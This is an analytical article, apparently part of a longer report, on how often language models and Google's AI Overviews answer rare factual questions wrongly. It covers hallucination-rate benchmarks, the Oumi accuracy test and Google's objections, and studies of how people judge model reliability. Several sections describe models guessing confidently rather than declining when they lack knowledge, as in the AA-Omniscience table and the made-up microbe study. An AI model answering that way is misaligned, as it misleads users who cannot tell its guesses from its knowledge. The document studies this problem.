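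Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". At least one prominent ranking has since begun to reward models for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding wrong answers on the questions a model does not get right. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of that test right and declines the rest would raise its expected total by guessing once more only if the guess had a better than 56% chance of being right.

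### How often leading models guess

The knowledge test in that index is AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched with about 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version released in October 2026, defines it as

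$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

It is roughly the share of questions on which a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The match is not exact, because lucky guesses count as correct and some wrong answers come from errors in the training text. The table gives rates from autumn 2026 and each model's reasoning effort.

| Model | Effort | Month | Hallucination rate |
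|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | September | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the September figures when GPT-6 Astra came out. The November figure comes from its post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the October rates come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the change in questions.

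The rates range from 4% to 92%, so confident guessing is not inevitable in a capable model. A small model can also have a low rate, as LFM3-1.7B does at 8%. Effort may matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.6 declined less often when it reasoned more.

A model that knows a lot can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It leads because it knows so much, but on the 21% of questions it did not get right, it guessed more often than it declined.

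How often a model guesses when it does not know the answer has a large effect on whether users can see a gap between common and rare facts. For example, two models might both get 95% of popular facts and 60% of obscure ones right, but one guesses on half of the questions it cannot answer and the other on 4%. When the frequent guesser gives an answer, it is wrong 2.6% of the time on popular facts and 25% of the time on obscure ones, and its wording does not show the difference. The cautious model declines 38% of the obscure questions, and only 2.6% of its answers to the rest are wrong, which matches the frequent guesser's error rate on popular facts. This example assumes that each model guesses at the same rate on both kinds of fact. AA-Omniscience does not sort its questions by popularity, so it cannot show whether real models do.

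Questions about things that do not exist are an extreme test of whether a model will decline to answer. *Beyond Questions* found large differences between models on invented subjects, and *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* found even larger ones. The latter asked 57 models about 200 made-up species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 gave a false answer only 2.5% of the time, yet on SimpleQA it answered 44% of questions wrongly and declined about 7%. Being allowed to answer "NA" probably helped, and a made-up species may be easier to recognise as unknown than a real fact the model has partly learned.

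Published hallucination rates can measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 51%. A rate calculated over all of a model's answers will be far lower than one calculated over only the questions it failed to get right. A reader who took the 2% as the risk on an obscure question could be badly misled.

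### Whether users learn to discount confidence

Confident wording does less harm if people learn to discount it. *Learning to Trust* (March 2026) found that people who received feedback learned to correct for misleading confidence signals. Whether that helps with rare facts depends on how often users find out that an answer was wrong.

A person who asks System A, the invented service that gets half of its tail questions wrong, 20 questions a week would ask about 52 tail questions a year and receive 26 wrong answers. If they checked one answer in ten, they would find two or three of those errors in about a hundred checks, and most of the other checks would show that the answer was correct. They might check answers about rare facts more often than answers about common ones, but answers about rare facts are also harder to check, as Saeed and Razniewski found with GPT-5 mini's encyclopedia.

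Feedback works best when a system's stated confidence varies. If a system is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, people can learn to read 90% as 60%, and to adjust lower figures differently. But when it states every answer with the same confidence, they can learn only its average accuracy, which mostly reflects common questions. To tell which answers are less reliable, they would need another cue, such as how obscure the subject is.

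Some users get quick feedback on unusual requests. A programmer who asks for code in a little-used language often learns of a mistake as soon as the code runs. But someone who asks for a minor local politician's birthday may copy the date into a family history or newspaper article and never learn that it was wrong.

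## The dispute over how accurate Google's AI Overviews are

Google's AI Overviews are summaries, written by a version of its Gemini model, that appear above the links on a search page and cite web pages as sources. Google has twice defended them by saying that critics had asked unusual questions. Even if that is true, AI Overviews could still be unreliable on rare searches, and Google has not published figures that would show whether they are.

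### Rocks, glue and data voids

Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing bad ones. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, describes one, shown to a reporter, which said eating the right rocks could be healthy because of their minerals. Another recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. A Google spokesperson called the examples "generally very uncommon queries".

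Google explained what went wrong in a blog post from the same month, *AI Overviews*. Before the rocks answer spread, practically no one had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously. Google calls this a "data void", a topic with little high-quality content. One of the few pages that addressed it was satire that a geological software maker had republished on its website. The overview linked to that page and repeated its advice. The glue tip came from a discussion forum.

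A data void is a question that people seldom ask and seldom write about. In the 2022 studies, search made models more accurate on obscure subjects, but it can help only if some page has the right answer, and in this case it found a joke. Publicity can also change what search finds. Roytburg cites a report in The Verge that Google was still recommending glue weeks later, now citing a news article about the original mistake.

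People can also fill a void on purpose. A 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes an example. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post claiming to have won a fictional hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. Google said most such examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

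### One in 7 million

The one error figure in the 2024 post is for content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This figure does not measure accuracy. Google was counting overviews with harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, so a wrong date in a biography would not normally be included.

The denominator is also unusual because it counts unique queries. A query that a million people typed counts once, the same as a query that one person typed, so rare queries have far more weight in this figure than in traffic. The figure would be good evidence about rare queries if Google had found every violation, but a bad answer that only one person saw is probably much harder to find than one that a million people saw.

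Google said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it already showed above its links, but it gave no accuracy figure for either.

Google also made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, and it stopped showing overviews for some queries, including nonsensical ones. This kind of abstention can reduce errors even if the model doesn't improve. BrightEdge, a marketing company, estimated that the share of searches with an overview fell from 84% to 15%. Roytburg reports that Google disputed this estimate too, partly because BrightEdge's queries were not a representative sample of Google's traffic.

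### The test of 2026

In April 2026, The New York Times published the results of a test it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions on which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often guessed wrongly. It found that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

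Oumi's software typed each question into Google and retried several times if no overview appeared. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's own model checked whether the cited passages supported each statement. Oumi analysed only overviews whose cited passages it could locate. The 91% is therefore a share of those overviews, and Oumi does not say how many of the 4,326 questions they covered. The retries may also have brought in questions for which Google usually shows no overview.

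An overview that answered the question correctly counted as correct even if it also contained false statements. In February, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. The share of correct overviews that lacked full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, so the newer overviews were more often right but harder to check.

Some of the errors had different causes from those of 2024. Google's system found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction. It also gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, citing a Wikipedia page that included both years. Neither error resulted from a data void, since the right answer was available online.

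AI Overviews also get common questions wrong. In the opening example of the Miami Herald article, data analyst Stephen Punwasi asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, even though a headline about it appeared just below. Many other people probably searched for the same thing, but one example cannot show how often such errors occur on common questions.

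Google said the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark was full of errors, and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

The objection to AI grading is weak. An AI grader can make mistakes, but Oumi had people check small samples of the grader's verdicts and adjusted its estimates for the errors they found. Google also uses AI models to grade answers on its own factual benchmarks. The other two objections are more serious.

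### What SimpleQA's questions represent

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be difficult. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human trainers wrote questions with a single, unchanging answer. For each question, the trainer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently. The question stayed in the set only if both trainers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

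Google is right that SimpleQA is not a sample of its traffic. None of the questions came from a search log, and the set leaves out recipes, current news, opinions and searches for a particular website. It also includes only questions that a model had answered incorrectly, which removed many easy ones. Overviews are therefore probably more accurate on ordinary factual searches than on SimpleQA. Maarten Sap, who studies language at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid".

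But SimpleQA is not a sample of rare searches either. It was built from questions that models got wrong, with no measure of how often people asked them. The trainers' habits also affected the mix. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google counted 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Real rare searches include misspellings, common questions in unusual words, and questions that no good web page answers. SimpleQA excludes that last group, which includes "How many rocks should I eat?", because two websites had to support every answer.

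SimpleQA is therefore likely to be harder than ordinary traffic but easier than searches that fall into a data void. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the benchmark is meant for models without internet access. Search makes the benchmark much easier. Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time without search in Google's tests, compared with 9% for the overviews in Oumi's test, although the two tests may have used different questions and model versions.

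Google's own benchmarks don't represent its search traffic any better. Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, and when they had to choose, they preferred those that leading models got wrong. For one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) began with questions that many users had shown an interest in, such as "kevin abstract hometown". These tended to be about "highly popular (and therefore easier) topics", so they chose the least frequent topics and kept only questions that five open models all got wrong. Their explanation supports both Google's claim that typical questions are easier than benchmark questions and the critics' suspicion that accuracy is lower on less popular topics.

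In an independent study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries, just over half of them about sports, over 40 days in March and April 2026. They broke the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Oumi's figure for SimpleQA questions was 33%.

The two studies checked claims differently, so the gap between their results may not mean that overviews do much better on popular searches. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi mostly used the passages that Google had cited. Oumi's stricter check would find more unsupported claims even if the overviews were equally good. Neither percentage is an error rate, because a claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it.

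### Errors in the answer key

SimpleQA does contain errors. When Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of its questions, they found real problems with about 3%, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. This hardly matters for a model that gets 40% right, but it could matter a great deal for one that gets 91% right. If SimpleQA's answer was wrong for 3% of the questions and the overview was right on all of those, the true error rate would be 6% instead of 9%.

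Haas and colleagues at Google found problems more often, removing 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. However, they had already favoured questions on which leading models were marked wrong, which is especially likely to happen when the official answer is itself wrong. The 12% figure is therefore probably too high for SimpleQA as a whole.

Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the original and corrected versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. The scores are close partly because Google made the corrected version harder after fixing the errors, so the small gap does not show that the errors are harmless. Removing faulty questions and accepting a range of answers to numerical questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models all got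 right, which lowered it to 55.6.

### How many wrong answers an hour

The New York Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The general formula is

$$\text{wrong overviews per hour} = S \times p \times e,$$

where $S$ is the number of searches per hour, $p$ is the share that show an overview, and $e$ is the share of those overviews that are wrong. Getting 51 million requires two assumptions: that every search shows an overview, so that $p$ is 1, and that searches resemble SimpleQA questions, so that $e$ is 9%.

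The assumption about $p$ is false. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found overviews on about 18% of their Google searches (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of trending queries a year later. Commercial estimates from July 2026 are 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The four figures come from different sets of queries, so they do not show how quickly the share has grown.

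No one outside Google knows $e$ for real searches. The table shows the number of wrong overviews per hour at three possible error rates.

| Searches that show an overview | 1% wrong | 3% wrong | 9% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 0.8 million | 2.3 million | 7.0 million |
| 18% | 1.0 million | 3.1 million | 9.2 million |
| 43% | 2.5 million | 7.4 million | 22 million |
| 100% | 5.7 million | 17 million | 51 million |

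The newspaper's figure of "tens of millions" is right only if overviews appear on a large share of searches and are wrong nearly as often as they are on SimpleQA. Google's objections make that figure unreliable, but the likely number is still large, since even the lowest estimate in the table is close to a million wrong answers an hour.

### How much search traffic is rare

In 2024, Google defended AI Overviews by saying that the queries behind the bad answers were uncommon. Each of them was, but uncommon queries together make up a large part of all searches. By Weinstein's figures, Google receives about two billion queries a day that it has never received before. If 18% of those showed an overview and, as an illustration, 5% of the overviews were wrong, Google would give about 18 million wrong answers a day to new queries.

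Search logs give another estimate of how common rare queries are. In 2008, Downey, Dumais and colleagues followed up their earlier work in *Understanding the Relationship between Searchers' Queries and Information Goals*, using records from more than 206,000 people in June 2006. They again called a query "tail" if it had not appeared in the previous week. Their results imply that people began about 35% of search sessions with a tail query. This is probably too high for Google, since a query that is new among 206,000 people may not be new among Google's billions of users.

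People had less success with tail queries in both studies. The table shows what they did next.

| Year of study | Next action | After a tail query | After other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Clicked a result | 49.5% | 58.0% |
| 2007 | Searched again | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| 2008 | Clicked a result | 57.9% | 72.5% |
| 2008 | Searched again | 35.7% | 20.7% |

The 2008 study counted only sessions in which the person clicked at least one result, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of Downey and colleagues from 2007. It used the last result a person clicked as a sign of which page they wanted. The first query was enough for 64% of people looking for a common page, but for only 27% of those looking for a rare one. Tail queries were longer, but Downey and colleagues found that they still did worse when compared with other queries of the same length.

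These results are about lists of links from 20 years ago, and search engines have improved since. The results still give a reason to expect more errors in overviews on rare queries, because an overview depends on the pages the search engine finds.

Overviews may also appear more often on rare queries than on common ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, questions made up 8% of all queries but 36% of those that produced an overview. Overviews appeared on 58% of queries with six or more words, compared with 10% of one-word queries. Long queries tend to be rarer, so rare queries probably make up a larger share of searches with overviews than of all searches. If so, even a representative sample of "what people are actually searching" would give rare queries too little weight in judging AI Overviews.

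Clicks are now a worse guide to whether a search succeeded. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. The study cannot show that overviews caused these differences. The log is also the same whether someone leaves after finding the right answer in an overview or after believing a wrong one. People clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits, so few checked the answer that way.

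### Data that would settle the dispute

Google could settle most of the dispute with a random sample of searches that showed an overview. It would need to publish:

- the share of overviews that were wrong, as judged by people with access to good sources;
- the same share for common, less common and rare queries, based on how often people had searched for each one in the past year;
- the share of searches in each of these groups that showed an overview;
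- the share of errors that could cause serious harm, such as wrong medical advice.

About 2,000 overviews per group would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point. If the rate were 1% for common queries and 2% for rare ones, Google's defence would be largely right. If the rates were 1% and 15%, Google would be right about most people's experience, but users would have good reason to distrust overviews on unusual questions.

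In its 2024 post, Google said that it had tested overviews before launch on samples of typical queries and on a proportion of its search traffic. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Rare searches can contain private details, but Google could let outside auditors grade the overviews for these searches on its premises and publish only the totals. Google may also have legal reasons for caution, since a German court has held it liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

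An error rate would still not show whether overviews leave people better or worse informed. The Decoder notes that Oumi did not test whether users would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes. To find out, Google could show some users an overview and others only the links, then ask both groups the question they had searched for. It would need to compare the groups separately on common and rare queries, since overviews might help with one and mislead people on the other.

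## How people guess what a model can do from one answer

Even if Google published its error rates on rare searches, most people would still judge AI Overviews by the answers they had seen. After one good answer, they have to guess whether the system can handle a different question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) were the first to define this guess formally, and they measured it in a survey. Seeing one answer usually did not change what people expected of another. So people don't seem to conclude from one good answer that a model can do everything, although they may overestimate it to begin with.

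### Why a better model can do worse in use

An ordinary evaluation fixes the mix of questions in advance. If $p(x)$ is the share of question $x$ in that mix, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when model $f$ answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's accuracy is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x)).$$

In real use, people decide what to ask, and their decision depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write the resulting mix as $h(x \mid f)$, which makes accuracy in use

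$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x)).$$

Changing the model affects accuracy in two ways, because the model gives different answers and people ask it different questions. Traffic-weighted accuracy reflects the second effect, since a service's traffic consists of questions that people thought were worth asking.

Vafa and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly and fail on single-variable calculus. Only the second can do multivariable calculus, which is normally the more advanced subject, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. With 100 questions of each type, the first would get 100 of 300 right and the second 200.

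Suppose that people try each model before deciding how to use it. They see that the first can only do arithmetic, so they ask it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and all its answers are right. They see the second succeed at multivariable calculus, assume that it can do all mathematics, and ask it all 300 questions. It gets 100 of them wrong. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, users get 100 points from the first model and $200 - 100c$ from the second. Users of the second model are therefore worse off whenever $c$ is greater than 1, even though it is the more capable model.

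A reversal like this can happen with any two models if the better one gets right every question the weaker one does but still makes at least one mistake, and the weaker one gets at least one question right. Vafa and colleagues prove this by imagining that people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen, since that depends on how people choose their questions.

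Vafa and colleagues suppose that people choose where to use a model by generalizing from answers they have already seen. After a person sees model $f$'s answer to one question, $x'$, the human generalization function, $b(x \mid x', f)$, gives their belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer another question, $x$, correctly. The person might then use the model only on questions where this belief is above some threshold.

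A special case is when a person sees a model answer a common question correctly and guesses how it will do on a rare one. The correct answer misleads them only if it makes them more confident that the model will get the rare question right, and their new confidence is higher than the model's real accuracy on questions like it.

### What people concluded from one answer

The survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven tasks came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. Online participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions.

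In a pilot with random pairs, most people's estimates did not change. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the survey in seven stages to find pairs that would change people's minds. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and took most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. They collected 18,972 examples, including a final test set of 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that BERT ranked as most likely to change beliefs. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs led most of the people who judged them to report a change.

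The changes that did occur were predictable from the text of the two questions. BERT predicted them with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People apparently considered what the questions were about. BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change someone's view of a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect their view of basic arithmetic. One participant explained an estimate by writing, "This question is just math, it should know".

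Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones. Over 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on pairs selected to change beliefs. The difference is consistent with earlier experiments described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. If people react more strongly to failure, a few visible errors on rare questions could undo the effect of many good answers to common ones. But the survey presented each answer as right or wrong, and a user who asks about an obscure fact often can't tell which it is.

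### Whether stronger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's beliefs would match eight models' actual performance. For each pair of questions, a model earns $b$ points if it gets the second question right and $\alpha(1-b)$ points if it doesn't, where $b$ is how likely the person thinks it is to be right. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on wrong answers and represents a more cautious user. Someone with $\alpha = 1$ would use a model when they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, and someone with $\alpha = 99$ would want to be 99% sure. The table gives the scores of four of the models.

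| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, ranked first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

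The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people would, on average, doubt a model on the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. These beliefs are BERT's estimates rather than survey responses. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs, and Vafa and colleagues report no margins of error for them. Under a second scoring rule, GPT-4 was still the best model at the 95% threshold and came last only at 99%.

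Making fewer mistakes also doesn't raise a model's score. Suppose that GPT-4 gets a quarter of the questions wrong and Alpaca two thirds, and that people accept answers in proportion to their beliefs. They would accept a wrong answer from GPT-4 on about 16% of questions and from Alpaca on about 41%. GPT-4 would be safer, even though people would be slightly more likely to accept any given mistake it made.

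People may plausibly misjudge a model more when it is usually right, because they see more right answers and come to expect them even on the questions it will get wrong. The survey may understate this effect, since people who know they are using a leading model might expect more of it from the start.

### What the survey can say about rare questions

The survey varied the topics of the questions, but not how often people ask them. It can show that people connect chemistry with metabolism, but not whether someone who sees a right answer about a famous chemist expects one about a forgotten chemist. To find out, researchers could pair common and rare questions on the same topic and compare people's expectations with the model's accuracy on each. Vafa and colleagues have released their data, so someone could start by rating the popularity of the subjects in the existing questions.

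Most beliefs did not change, which is evidence against the idea that one good answer makes people trust a model on everything. People could still trust a model too much on rare questions, because they may have expected too much of it before they saw any answers in the survey. Someone who thinks a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly will be too optimistic about topics where its real chance is 20%, even if no single answer changes their mind. Small changes could also add up over hundreds of answers, and the survey measured the effect of only one.

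Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison of how well people predict answers from models and from other people. Participants saw answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. When they expected a right answer, they were correct more often about people than about models. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports this as a general finding, although it comes from 585 pairs of questions on two tasks. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly found, in a different setting, that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

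Ashesh Rambachan, who co-wrote the survey, told MIT that the way people judge each other's abilities fails with language models because they "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". In one case, Llama-2 correctly calculated how much of an increase in income a household would spend, then got a basic sum wrong. Obscure facts may mislead people in the same way. Someone who can name the bassist of a minor Scottish band probably knows a lot about Scottish bands, but a model that can name the bassist may be unable to answer questions about the drummer.

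### When users cannot see the weak spots

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives an economic theory of the same problem. Users want to know how reliable a model is on their task, but they usually see only general signs of its quality, such as benchmark scores. Gans compares the model to a bridge. Its knowledge forms the pylons, and it has to fill in the spans between them, which are weaker when they are longer.

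Suppose that the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. Someone who walks across, however, spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

An engineer's report that the spans average 5 metres would mislead a walker who considers any span over 6 metres unsafe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, where the pylons stand at random, the span containing a randomly chosen point is on average twice as long as the average span. Doubling the number of pylons halves all the spans, but the walker still spends the same share of the distance on the longer ones.

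According to this theory, users meet more of a model's weaknesses than an average suggests. The opposite happens if common questions make a model look better than it is. The two accounts differ because Gans assumes that users' questions are spread evenly along the bridge, while real questions cluster around popular subjects, which training text also covers best. If the walker spent 80% of their time on the short spans, the average span under their feet would be 3.2 metres, and the bridge would feel safer than the engineer's report suggested. They would then have little warning before stepping onto an 8-metre span.

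In Gans's model, a user who knows where a tool is reliable can benefit from it even when its average quality is too low to justify using it without that knowledge. Users who don't know where it is unreliable may trust it too much, but they may also avoid a useful tool altogether because they fear a rare failure.

### Missed help and bad advice in a quiz tournament

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how people use a model's answers when something is at stake. They ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the bonus rounds, a team of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly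 chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time.

The table shows how often teams kept a wrong answer when an AI teammate had offered the right one, and how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| | Wrong at first, kept it despite correct AI help | Right at first, switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
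| Neither AI agreed with the team | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Teams missed help from the AI more often than they gave up a right answer, with about 39 cases against 11, which is evidence against the idea that people simply trust AI too much. But in 604 of the 666 cases where a team was right at first, at least one AI teammate agreed with it, so the team had little reason to switch. When neither AI agreed with the team, teams that were right gave up their answer 12.9% of the time, while teams that were wrong missed the right answer only 2.0% of the time. About half of the missed help came from just 31 cases in which one AI had repeated the team's mistake.

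These figures leave out most of the wrong answers that teams accepted. On about half of the questions, the players had no answer or were unsure, and they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Gor and colleagues count accepting a wrong answer as over-reliance only if the team had started with the right one, which unsure teams rarely did. In a quiz, taking a doubtful answer is sensible when the alternative is no answer. People who ask about an obscure fact outside a quiz usually have no answer or are unsure too, but they may do better to keep looking than to accept an answer with about a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

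In other rounds, the agents could answer on their own, and teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Teams muted agents up to 30% more on topics where the agents struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them on for literature and military history. So people can adjust their trust in a system by subject, as they would need to do for common and rare questions. But 73% of the mutings came later than the best time in hindsight, sometimes after the agent had already lost points for the team.

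The players had advantages that most users lack. They knew the subjects well, soon found out which answers were right, and got better at choosing between AI answers over the rounds. The writers had also made the questions hard for both people and AI, so the players had no long run of easy successes to make them complacent.

### What evaluators infer from a test

Evaluators also generalize when they take a high exam score as a sign that a model understands a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when this is justified. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

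Let $F_h$ be the set of ways people might interpret a concept, including the correct one, $f^*$. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions $S$ such that any interpretation in $F_h$ that answers every question in $S$ correctly must be $f^*$. Let $F_l$ be the set of ways a model might interpret the concept. If $F_l$ and $F_h$ are the same, an exam designed for people is also a valid test of models. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model might pass the exam and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

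To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. It also got about 28% of the questions on recognising examples wrong. The published failure rate for those questions is 55% because it is scaled so that guessing scores 100%. When a model had also used the concept correctly several times, it did only modestly better on later tasks.

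A second test covered more subjects. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, the researchers had it write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. Claude, for example, correctly identified second cousins, then wrote a similar question, answered "third cousins" and marked that answer wrong. On average, a model's grade was wrong or unexpected about 31% of the time, which is a failure rate of 62% on the same scale.

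*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. Without a human failure rate, the study cannot support its central claim that models fail in ways people do not. The researchers reply only with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. The post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

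The argument about exams does not depend on the exact rates. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source. It is doubtful that the score also applies to different kinds of questions, yet an evaluator who uses a score on common questions to predict performance on rare ones assumes that it does. For facts, this assumption would be unsafe even when testing people. A few good questions can show whether someone has grasped a concept, because concepts have rules. But no rule connects one person's birthday to another's, so getting famous people's birthdays right does not show that a person or model knows those of obscure people.

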